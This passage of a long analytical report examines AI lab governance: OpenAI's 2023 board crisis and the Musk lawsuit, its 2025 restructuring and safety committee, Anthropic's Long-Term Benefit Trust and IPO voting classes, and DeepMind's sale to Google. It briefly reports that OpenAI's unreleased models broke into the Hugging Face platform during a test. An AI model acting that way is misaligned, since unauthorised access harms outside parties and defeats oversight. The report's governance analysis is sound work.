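As part of the deal, OpenAI agreed to an outside review, and the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to carry it out. OpenAI published only a summary, in March 2024. The lawyers found that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development, had led to the firing. They concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Altman then rejoined the board.

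### The reasons given under oath

The testimony in 2026 gave a fuller account of the directors' reasons. Sutskever said he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year. At the directors' request, he wrote a 52-page document accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Toner described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight, and said there had been "no one single cause".

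McCauley said this mattered for safety because OpenAI's structure was supposed to resist pressure from investors, but it worked only if managers kept the board informed. She said the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* gives examples from her testimony. Altman hadn't told the board about the decision to launch ChatGPT in 2022. He had also misled another director about whether McCauley wanted Toner off the board, after Toner published a paper with some implied criticism of OpenAI's safety policy.

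Musk's lawyers also accused Altman of releasing a model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and of falsely telling colleagues that it didn't need one. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom the lawyers paid $1,500 an hour as an expert on non-profits, testified that no board should accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. But Schizer had to assume that the accusations were true, and the jury never decided whether they were.

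Altman denied being dishonest, saying that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Many of the people involved had something to gain or lose. Musk owned a competing lab. Sutskever had founded another, but he still held a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion, so his criticism of Altman could have cost him money.

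### What the court decided

Musk claimed that Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves. He asked for up to $150 billion to go to the non-profit and both men to lose their positions. OpenAI answered that nobody had promised to keep it a non-profit forever and Musk's donations had come without conditions.

On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that they stopped at the first item on the verdict form, which concerned timing. The time limit was three years, and Musk sued in 2024. The jury found that he had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). The verdict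 was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims as too late. The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California (The Decoder, 2026). The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reports that the judge hinted he would struggle, because when the time limit ran out is a question of fact and the jury had plenty of evidence for its answer. Even a successful appeal might only lead to another trial.

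The case also shows how hard it is for private citizens to enforce a charity's mission. Musk had given the charity tens of millions of dollars, which made him one of the few people outside government with any chance of getting such a claim to trial. He still lost before the jury reached the main question.

### Why the board lost

Murray and Andhov (2026), in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, see the crisis as a failure of non-profit control. In their view, the board did what its founders had designed it to do, but commercial interests defeated it. Altman has similarly said that the board had the legal power to fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called a governance failure.

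The board's legal power to fire Altman clearly wasn't enough, because it couldn't make 700 people work for someone else. An ordinary company's board could also lose its staff by firing a popular founder, so this weakness isn't specific to non-profits. The non-profit form was supposed to add protection from investors. It did stop Microsoft from voting the directors out, but Microsoft didn't need a vote because it could offer the staff jobs.

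Perhaps a more skilful board would have won. The directors gave almost no explanation, even though Sutskever had written 52 pages of examples. They also seem to have prepared badly for the reaction. Sutskever testified that he avoided the internet for most of the weekend and didn't know at first about Microsoft's plan to absorb OpenAI's staff. The directors had a reason for secrecy before the vote, since a warning would have given Altman time to organise his supporters, but their vagueness afterwards is harder to explain.

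A better explanation of Altman's firing might not have saved the board. Sutskever and Murati had discussed removing him "for a long time" and knew the complaints better than almost anyone, yet both signed the letter demanding his return. Sutskever, at least, signed because he feared the company would collapse. More openness might have won over some employees, but it wouldn't have removed that fear.

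The dispute may also have had little to do with safety. WilmerHale's findings and the board's original statement both support this reading. The testimony makes it harder to separate the dispute from safety, because part-time directors can't oversee safety if the chief executive misleads them. They might reasonably fire a chief executive for dishonesty before they can point to a dangerous model, since the dishonesty could be why they don't know about one.

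When the directors tried to remove the chief executive, they weren't trying to stop a particular release, and they didn't show employees evidence of a particular danger. Staff who cared about safety might have supported them if they had. The crisis is therefore strong evidence that a board may be unable to remove a popular chief executive, but weaker evidence that it couldn't delay a dangerous model. Employees and investors would lose much less from a delay than from the collapse of the company, so they would have less reason to revolt.

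This case shows that a legally independent board can't always enforce its decisions. A single case can't show how often such boards fail, or whether OpenAI would have been more or less careful as an ordinary company. It also can't separate the effect of legal form from that of competition. The employees' threat to leave was credible because Microsoft wanted OpenAI's researchers and had the computing power to put them to work at once. If no other company could have offered them that, the same directors, with the same legal powers and the same poor explanation, would have been in a much stronger position.

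## OpenAI's 2025 restructuring and the safety powers it created

A year after its board failed to remove Altman, OpenAI proposed ending the non-profit's control of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware made it drop that plan. In October 2025 they accepted a deal that left the non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, with less power over the business than before. The deal also put the non-profit's safety powers into documents that the two states can enforce.

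### From the first plan to the settlement

Under the December 2024 plan, a new PBC would have run all of OpenAI. The non-profit would have become a minority shareholder with staff to do charitable work in health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain puts the stake then under discussion at about $30 billion, or 9% to 19% of the company. The attorneys general would also have lost most of their power over the business.

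Altman had been considering a new structure since his brief removal, according to Axios' *OpenAI scuttles for-profit transformation* (2025), but OpenAI also needed money. He wrote in a letter to staff (OpenAI, 2025) that making its services widely available would take hundreds of billions of dollars and perhaps eventually trillions. He argued that the profit caps had made sense when one lab seemed likely to dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". He didn't explain why, but presumably a capped lab struggles to attract investors who can get uncapped returns from its rivals. If so, this is one of the clearer cases of competition changing a lab's legal form.

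Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024, when the plan had only been reported in the press. In April 2025 more than 30 experts, including nine former OpenAI employees, urged Delaware and California to intervene, as Goldman (2025) reported. On 5 May OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control after all, and its chairman, Bret Taylor, credited talks with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. OpenAI did not concede that it had broken the law, and ten days later OpenAI (2025) assured California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that it "is and will remain fully compliant" with the law.

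The two states spent the next five months negotiating the details. Not For Private Gain's comparison shows how much of the old structure survived:

| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Does the non-profit control the business? | Yes, including its management | No | It appoints the directors and has a veto on safety |
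| Does the non-profit govern AGI? | Yes | No | No |
| Non-profit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | About $30 billion | 26%, about $130 billion, and possibly more shares later |

The non-profit's loss of the right to govern AGI may matter most in the long run. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology used to exclude AGI, so the non-profit could have decided never to sell AGI. Now it can withhold AGI only by using its safety powers or replacing the company's directors.

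### What the safety terms require

The California Attorney General put the state's terms in a signed memorandum, which ends only if both sides agree. Delaware agreed not to object to the restructuring on the condition that OpenAI make similar commitments, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The document adds that under Delaware law the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity".

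| Safety term | Who can enforce it | What would show its use |
|---|---|---|
| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | The Foundation, by replacing directors; the attorneys general, in court | Board records of a safety decision that cost the company money |
| The Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release | The Foundation, through its contract with the company; the attorneys general | A dated request and a postponed release |
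| The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them | The Foundation; the attorneys general, if its directors neglect the mission | A change in the list of directors |
| At least two Foundation directors stay off the company's board | The attorneys general | The lists of directors |
| The attorneys general receive notices and briefings | The attorneys general | A lawsuit or investigation, since the briefings are private |

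OpenAI's certificate of incorporation requires directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding "safety and security" issues. This clause restrains reckless directors and also protects cautious ones if a shareholder sues them for holding back a profitable model. The clause applies to directors, but employees make most of the daily decisions about how to test a model. OpenAI also hasn't explained how broadly it interprets "safety and security." Directors could still approve a risky model if they sincerely believed that humanity would be worse off with a less careful rival in the lead.

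The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, and a contract gives it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. It can halt a release even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its power before release is less clear. The committee oversees development as well as deployment, but the only halt California's memorandum mentions is to a release. Unreleased models can also do damage, as OpenAI's did in July 2026 when they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. The contract may settle whether the committee can intervene before release, but OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority.

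The shareholders' power to remove directors poses little threat to the Foundation's control. According to OpenAI, the Foundation held a 26% stake in October 2025, Microsoft held 27%, and employees and other investors held 47%. If votes follow shares, removing a director against the Foundation's wishes would take about 90% of the other shares to reach the required two-thirds, which is impossible without Microsoft. The Foundation would then choose the replacement. A bigger weakness is that the Foundation's board can give up the special stock that lets it appoint directors. The Foundation would have to give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, but the memorandum doesn't require the state's consent.

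The limit on board overlap is modest. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors, including Altman, also sit on the company's board. The other two are Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. Six votes make a majority, so at least four of the nine shared directors would have to support any action against the company's directors. OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance".

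California's attorney general can meet senior company managers every quarter and members of a Foundation committee twice a year, and can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review major transactions. The state must also receive advance notice of any material change to the safety committee's authority. Not For Private Gain points out that the attorneys general could, in principle, intervene if the committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons.

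### One release, from a failed test to a halt

Suppose OpenAI plans to release a model on 30 June. On 10 June a tester finds that, despite its safeguards, it can guide an untrained person through the hardest steps of making a pathogen. Several people would then have to act:

1. The tester has to report the result. A staff body, the Safety Advisory Group, then has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough, as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires.
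2. Altman or a delegate has to decide whether to go ahead. If they postpone the release, the committee has no need to use its veto. Suppose they think a quick fix will do and keep the date.
3. Someone has to tell the committee. Kolter has a right to everything the company's directors regularly receive, and to any other safety information they get. If managers don't tell the directors about the test, he has no such right to the result. The Foundation can ask for access to research and staff, but it has to know what to ask for.
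4. The committee has to order a halt. Apart from Kolter and Christiano, any members also sit on the board of the company whose release they would be stopping.
5. The company has to obey. If it refuses, the Foundation can go to court over the contract or replace the directors.
6. If the Foundation does nothing, an attorney general has to step in. California's memorandum doesn't require OpenAI to report a failed test between the quarterly meetings, so by then the model could have been public for weeks.

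The third step looks like the weakest. In 2023, the outside directors had full board seats and still complained that managers didn't keep them informed, so Kolter's right to observe the company's meetings doesn't guarantee he will hear about a bad result.

### The committee's record

Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and that its questions had held up a model "many other times." He said nobody had pushed back. Perhaps managers accept the committee's authority, or perhaps it has asked only for delays that did little harm to the business. It also isn't clear that the settlement made these delays possible, since the committee's authority dates from September 2024 and both formal requests may have come before the restructuring.

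On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it was holding back its GPT-6.1 Astra model. The company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) attributes the delay to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers. Managers seem to have stopped this release themselves, at the second step of the example. They also had reasons unrelated to OpenAI's legal form, since the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump and after months of bad publicity.

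The Hugging Face incident was a harder test of the committee. OpenAI has assigned the committee to oversee the investigation but hasn't disclosed whether anyone told it about the earlier warning signs. California's attorney general is also investigating, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published a year after the settlement.

Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed OpenAI's compliance with 20 terms of the settlement in September 2026. The group, which regards the restructuring as a loss for the public, judged OpenAI compliant on five terms and presumed compliance with eight more, mostly because it found no public evidence to the contrary. It found possible breaches of three, questioning whether the company had put the mission first in its safety decisions, given the Hugging Face incident, whether it had given the Foundation enough resources, and whether a majority of its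 directors were really independent.

The group found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff to help oversee the company. The committee's members are part-time directors, and reviewing a frontier model's test results is a lot of work. Taylor testified that the company "ensures safety" and called the non-profit a "grantmaking organization", although the non-profit holds the safety veto.

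On board independence, the *OpenAI Report Card* cites OpenAI's $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras. Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held shares in Cerebras. OpenAI's board decides for itself which directors count as independent.

Christiano's appointment met the requirement for a second separate director several weeks before the deadline. But as of early December 2026, over a month after the settlement's first anniversary, OpenAI does not appear to have published its first annual report on progress towards the mission.

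### The Foundation's money

The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million and ended it as the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the Foundation's tax filing lists $140.2 billion in shares and rights to another $26.8 billion. The Foundation gave away about $41 million that year. In March 2026 it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. By September its stake was worth close to $200 billion, and $1 billion would be about 0.5% of that. American private foundations must spend 5% a year, but the Foundation is not legally a private foundation, and shares in an unlisted company are hard to sell.

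This wealth gives the Foundation a reason to dislike delays. If halting a model lowered the company's value by 1%, the Foundation would lose about $2 billion on paper, twice its planned grants for the year. Directors who want to fund cures for diseases may find that loss hard to ignore, even though they can't keep the money themselves and the ban on considering shareholders' financial interests should also cover the Foundation's own shares.

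The Foundation will also receive more shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. From the October 2025 valuation of about $500 billion, that would mean a value of roughly $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same. This incentive may discourage OpenAI from ever keeping its Charter promise to step aside for a rival. Not For Private Gain worries that it also rewards speed, but that may be the smaller danger, since a month's delay would hardly matter over 15 years. The settlement requires the company to publish the Charter, and the promise was still there in September 2026. But the promise isn't in the certificate of incorporation, so in Not For Private Gain's view it doesn't legally bind the company.

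### The postponed listing

In June 2026, OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a stock market listing, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). In July it added two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both boards. Dina's *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (2026) linked their appointment to a possible listing in 2027.

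In September, Altman ruled out a 2026 listing for OpenAI, telling Fortune that "given everything happening with safety" it would be an "ill-advised moment". *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI must be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders", which was why it had put up with its complicated structure. *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) quotes him as saying he was happy to do the safety work "as a private company". That suggests he expects a listing to make costly safety decisions harder.

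Safety may not have been the only reason for the delay. Ma notes that OpenAI was already leaning towards 2027 in June, when markets were unsettled and shares in the newly listed SpaceX had fallen sharply.

A listing wouldn't by itself end the Foundation's control. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to create new shares that can vote in director elections, and the Foundation must notify California before agreeing to weaken its own rights. But selling new shares would reduce the Foundation's stake. If it fell to 20%, the other shareholders would need about 83% of their shares to remove a director, instead of 90%. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that both the Foundation's special stock and the committee's contract would survive a listing.

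### Is the control illusory?

Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the non-profit's control "illusory" and saw "no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values on the for-profit" (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The Foundation appoints every director no matter how few ordinary shares it owns. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* therefore confuses ownership with control when it argues that the Foundation's board has in effect given up nearly three-quarters of its control by owning only 26% of the company. The overlap between the Foundation's board and the company's is a better reason to doubt the non-profit's control. OpenAI did not respond when CalMatters asked what safeguards would preserve the Foundation's independence.

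Jennings answered that OpenAI had agreed to a structure that "requires primacy for safety and security", and added that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". Bonta promised to keep "a close eye" on the company. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* calls the arrangement "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry".

Weissman's claim was too strong even in 2025, because the non-profit's board had fired Altman two years earlier, although it couldn't keep him out. Kolter's testimony has since weakened the claim further. The committee's veto over releases seems to be real, but there is no public record of it stopping a model that Altman was determined to release. Outside safety, the Foundation's control depends mostly on whether nine people are willing to discipline a board they also sit on.

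When he joined the committee, Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asked the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Two delays to unnamed models on unknown dates are weak evidence by that standard.

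## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Christiano was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust before he joined OpenAI's safety committee. Unlike that committee, the trustees can't halt the release of a model. Their main power is to choose most of Anthropic's directors, who can halt a release.

### The original design

Anthropic's founders wrote an early version of the trust into their first investment documents in 2021 and set up the current one in 2023. Anthropic argued then that customers and suppliers can bargain with a company over the harm it does them, but the public can't. It therefore wanted most of its directors to answer to people with no financial stake in the company.

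The trust has five seats. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose new trustees after consulting Anthropic. They must make sure that the company balances profit against its stated purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Willison (2026) quotes the company's 2021 certificate of incorporation, where the wording was humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement". Both versions are vague enough to leave the trustees a lot of discretion.

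The founding documents give trustees three main powers:

- They can elect and remove some of the directors through a special class of stock, Class T. The number rose in stages so that Anthropic could correct mistakes in an untested design. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* gives the dates: two of five directors from July 2024 and three from November 2024.
- They receive advance notice of certain major decisions. These include transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares, according to a pseudonymous writer, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*.
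- They can ask the company for information and resources. The trust's lawyers explained on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that Anthropic may refuse for some purposes, such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding clearly unreasonable expense.

None of these powers gives the trustees a veto. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that Anthropic's prospectus explicitly denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. To stop a dangerous release, the trustees would have to hear about it, persuade the directors they had appointed, and replace any who disagreed. Those directors would then have to order managers to delay the release or replace the chief executive. As at OpenAI, hearing about the danger in time may be the hardest step.

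### The shareholders' override

The trust's lawyers described three ways to change its powers. Trustees can agree on a change with shareholders, and could agree on one with directors until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this shareholder power a "failsafe" for an experiment that might go wrong, and designed the required majority to grow with the trust's power.

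The certificate in force in 2024 made the trust's special stock hard to change. Shareholders needed either 85% of the company's general votes, excluding the trust's own, or approval in several separate votes, including 75% of the votes of preferred shareholders from after the first investment round. They also needed approval from 75% of the board. On a board of five, that meant four directors, including at least two of the three the trust could appoint.

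Investors may have had an easier way to override the trust. In the certificate that Anthropic adopted in September 2026, loops found no provision for a shareholder override and concluded that the mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell what majority an override required or whether directors had any say.

### Slow appointments and a brief majority

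The trust could have appointed a majority of the board from November 2024 but didn't until April 2026. In Anthropic (2026), the trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, names two of its appointees, Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings. By elimination, loops infers that the trust also chose Chris Liddell. On 14 April the trust added Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, which gave its appointees four of the seven board seats.

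That majority lasted about a month. Kreps resigned in May, and the trust had still not filled the seat in early October, although it had the right to appoint a majority of the board. The board then had three directors appointed by the trust and three by shareholders. Under the certificate, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could usually break a tie.

The trust also had trouble keeping its seats full. Jason Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024, and the trust was slow to replace them. Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson left in January 2026, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June. In August Cuéllar left to become an Anthropic executive, which reduced the trust to three members. The physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October. Only Shah remains from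 the original five trustees.

Cuéllar's move shows a gap in the rule against owning shares. A trustee who hopes for a senior job at Anthropic has a financial reason to stay on good terms with its managers, even without equity. Nothing suggests this influenced Cuéllar, but a waiting period before trustees could join the company would remove the doubt.

Some public information about the trust comes only from unnamed sources. *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said that trustees earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and often attend board meetings. Anthropic has confirmed that trustees advise the board and managers and have no financial stake in the company. A fixed fee gives trustees no reason to chase profit, though it may make them reluctant to risk their seats.

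Trustees also reportedly encouraged Anthropic to limit the release of its Mythos model. If so, they influenced at least one commercially important decision just by giving advice. But Anthropic's managers might have limited the release anyway, and the reports don't show what the trustees could have done if managers had refused.

### What the public offering changed

Anthropic announced on 1 June 2026 that it had confidentially filed a draft prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The filing began a reorganisation of voting rights that affected the trust, although the filing itself did not. In August, Weinberg and Pau, citing unnamed sources, reported that the founders would get extra votes. In September, The Information reported in *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* that the company was asking shareholders to approve the plan.

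Anthropic's prospectus, published on 26 October, confirmed the reports. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that trading began on 19 November at $111.50 a share, 34% above the offer price of $83, and briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*), although by Zinner's figures the company's proceeds were about $117 billion.

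Anthropic now has five classes of common stock:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Effect on the trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Holders have no say over the trust's four board seats |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | Protects the trust from investors but gives the founders three board seats |
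| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of seven directors | The source of its power, with no expiry date |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | Can help the founders overrule the trust |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Keeps important suppliers out of most votes |

The founders needed Class F to keep control. By Lichtenberg's figures, each of the seven owns about 240 million ordinary shares, and together they hold roughly a tenth of the company. Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of them can now decide how the controlling share votes. If no majority agrees, that share's votes follow those of the Class A shareholders.

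Dina (2026) reports in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that founders can also confidentially name a ranked list of successors, so the public may not know who is next in line to help control the company. Benjamin Mann, whom Anthropic still describes as a co-founder, has no part in the arrangement.

The founders have mixed financial motives. At the offer price, each one's shares were worth about $20 billion, but all seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave each with about $4 billion. As in Glaeser and Shleifer's non-profits, keeping less of the gains weakens the temptation to cut corners, but a higher share price would still mean more money for the causes the founders support.

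The trust and the founders can block each other on some matters. Delaware law generally requires both the board and the shareholders to approve a merger or a change to the certificate of incorporation. Directors appointed by the trust could refuse to propose a merger that the founders wanted, and the founders could vote down one that those directors favoured.

### Who would win a dispute?

Suppose managers plan to release a profitable model in June, but the trust's four directors want three more months of safety tests. Investors object that a rival will get ahead. The result depends on who joins them:

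| Who opposes the delay | Who prevails | Why |
|---|---|---|
| All the public shareholders | The trust | They have less than half of the general vote and no vote on its directors |
| The public shareholders and at least four founders | The trust | The founders can fill three board seats, but they lose the board vote 4–3 |
| The same people, while one of the trust's seats is empty | The founders | The board splits 3–3 and the chief executive breaks the tie |
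| The same people and one of the trust's own directors | The founders, at least at first | They win the board vote 4–3, but the trust can replace the director and try again |
| The founders and employees together | The founders and employees | They can overrule the trust |

The third case assumes that Anthropic kept the tie-breaking rule from the certificate that applied before the listing. The last case relies on Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus. *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (Business Standard, September) had described the employees' shares more narrowly, as tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues.

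Investors can't override the trust without the founders, who hold 50.1% of the votes. If the old 85% rule still applied, all the other shareholders together would have only 49.9%, and the founders would need about 70% of those votes to reach 85%. If employees voted with them, they might not need outside investors. The founders set up the trust mainly as a counterweight to investors, but a disagreement with the founders is now a greater threat to it.

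In 2023, OpenAI's staff had power over the board only because they could leave together. Anthropic's employees also have votes. If the trust's directors fired Amodei, the employees could threaten to resign and could also help the founders overrule the trust. This might protect the company from a foolish board, or it might equally protect a popular chief executive whom the board had good reason to remove.

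### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic wanted assurances that the US military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept any restrictions. Anthropic kept its limits, and in late February 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

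Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*, and courts have ruled differently on the two designations. A federal court in California ruled on 27 August that one was unlawful retaliation (AllMind, *Anthropic IPO Preview*). On 25 September an appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

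This is good evidence that Anthropic will accept commercial losses to keep some limits on how customers use its models. It gave up government business and exposed itself to a sanction that could have frightened off other customers. The refusal may have harmed the company less than its leaders feared, since investors valued it at over $2 trillion nine months later. It may even have helped with recruitment and sales, but the leaders couldn't have known any of this in February.

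The confrontation provides much less evidence about the trust. It took place before the trust had appointed a majority of the board, and it's unclear whether trustees played any part. OpenAI also had a public mission and people charged with protecting it, yet it signed. OpenAI said that its agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force, so the two labs may have disagreed about contract terms or about how far to trust the government. Their leaders' judgment probably explains the different decisions better than their legal structures do.

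A rival quickly took the business, as Fried and Reiter would predict. Anthropic could keep Claude out of work it objected to but couldn't stop the Pentagon from getting AI from another company. Other labs have seen that refusing can bring a heavy penalty.

A limit on development would be a harder test than the Pentagon dispute. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon and keep training its next model, whereas a pause would let every rival gain ground. In the same month as the dispute, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own if necessary, and Amodei has since called for labs to slow down together. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making self-improving AI the core of Anthropic's business plan and warning that the company will lose to its rivals without it. Directors who wanted to slow that work would have to oppose the plan Anthropic presented when it sold its shares. The Pentagon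 dispute doesn't show whether they would, or whether the founders would let them.

### The critics and the company's reply

Mowshowitz calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees' backgrounds support this. Shah runs a global health charity, Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Bernanke is an economist and Stubbs is a physicist. Unlike Christiano, none of them built a career in AI safety research. Anthropic replies that advanced AI will affect health, security and society as well as technology, so it needs trustees who understand those fields. Such a mix is reasonable for choosing directors, but the lack of safety expertise makes the trustees more dependent on others to tell them when a model is dangerous.

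Secrecy is easier to fix. In October 2026, loops asked Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement that might restrict how the trust chooses directors. Companies often keep contracts private, but Anthropic promotes the trust as a protection for the public, and the public can't judge how strong that protection is without knowing how others can override it.

Anthropic defends the founders' votes by arguing that the seven are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Their control could let the company make an expensive safety decision that public investors would reject. But Zuckerberg and Musk have the same freedom at their companies. Anthropic added a trust because its founders didn't want safety to depend only on who was in charge. If the founders became less cautious, the trust would be the main internal check on them, but they could remove it with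 the employees' help.

Anthropic argues that it must stay at the frontier, and make money, to do useful safety research and influence other labs. Trustees who accept this will seldom see a reason to slow the company down. The signatories of a November 2026 statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" object to this kind of racing. The Trust is poorly placed to stop it because it has no authority over strategy.

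Anthropic's most persuasive reply is that it never claimed to have solved the problem. In 2023 it called the trust an experiment and said it wasn't ready to recommend the design to others, but it didn't specify what result would count as failure. Bahl and Robinson both praised the company's commitment to safety when they left, but they did so in Anthropic's own announcement. There is no public record of trustees removing a director or of directors they had appointed outvoting the founders, which could mean that the trustees and founders agree or that the trustees avoid conflict.

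## Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI: labs inside ordinary companies

DeepMind's founders worried about the dangers of AI from the start, as the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic did, and they wanted to protect their technology from commercial pressure. But in 2014 they sold the lab to Google, an ordinary commercial owner, and then spent years asking for a more independent structure, which Google refused. Anthropic's founders, who had the same aim, set up their trust while they still controlled the company.

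### The conditions of the sale

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI. The magazine article *DeepMind and Google* says that they raised £2 million, including £1.4 million from the investor Peter Thiel, and that Google bought the company for $600 million in January 2014.

The founders set two conditions: Google had to create an ethics board to oversee DeepMind's technology, and it had to keep that technology out of military use. Outsiders could not check whether Google had met the first condition. The Guardian asked both companies several times who sat on the board and what it discussed. The only on-the-record answer came in January 2016, when Hassabis said that the board had met and was "progressing very well", but that it was internal.

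Nobody independent could enforce the conditions either. They were part of a private deal between Google and DeepMind's sellers, and the founders now worked for Google. If the founders thought Google had broken the conditions, they could complain, resign or sue. DeepMind had no equivalent of the attorneys general who supervise OpenAI's charity.

DeepMind's leaders then tried to change the lab's legal form. The options they put to Google included a partial spin-out and a structure used by non-profit groups, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). The founders thought no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build, according to TechYes' *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*. Google ended the talks in April 2021. Singh reports that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives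 would review DeepMind's work instead.

Google had little reason to agree to give DeepMind more independence. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019 and would still have needed someone to pay for its research. Google would have been funding a lab it no longer fully controlled, just as the lab's work was becoming valuable.

Cautious founders tend to choose protective legal forms, which makes it hard to tell whether a lab's safety commitments reflect its legal form or its founders. DeepMind helps with this problem because its founders wanted a protective form and Google refused. If legal form matters a great deal, DeepMind should have made or kept weaker safety commitments than Anthropic and OpenAI, despite its founders' similar concerns. The comparison is still rough, because DeepMind's founders agreed to sell to Google, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's founders had chosen not to work there.

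### After ChatGPT

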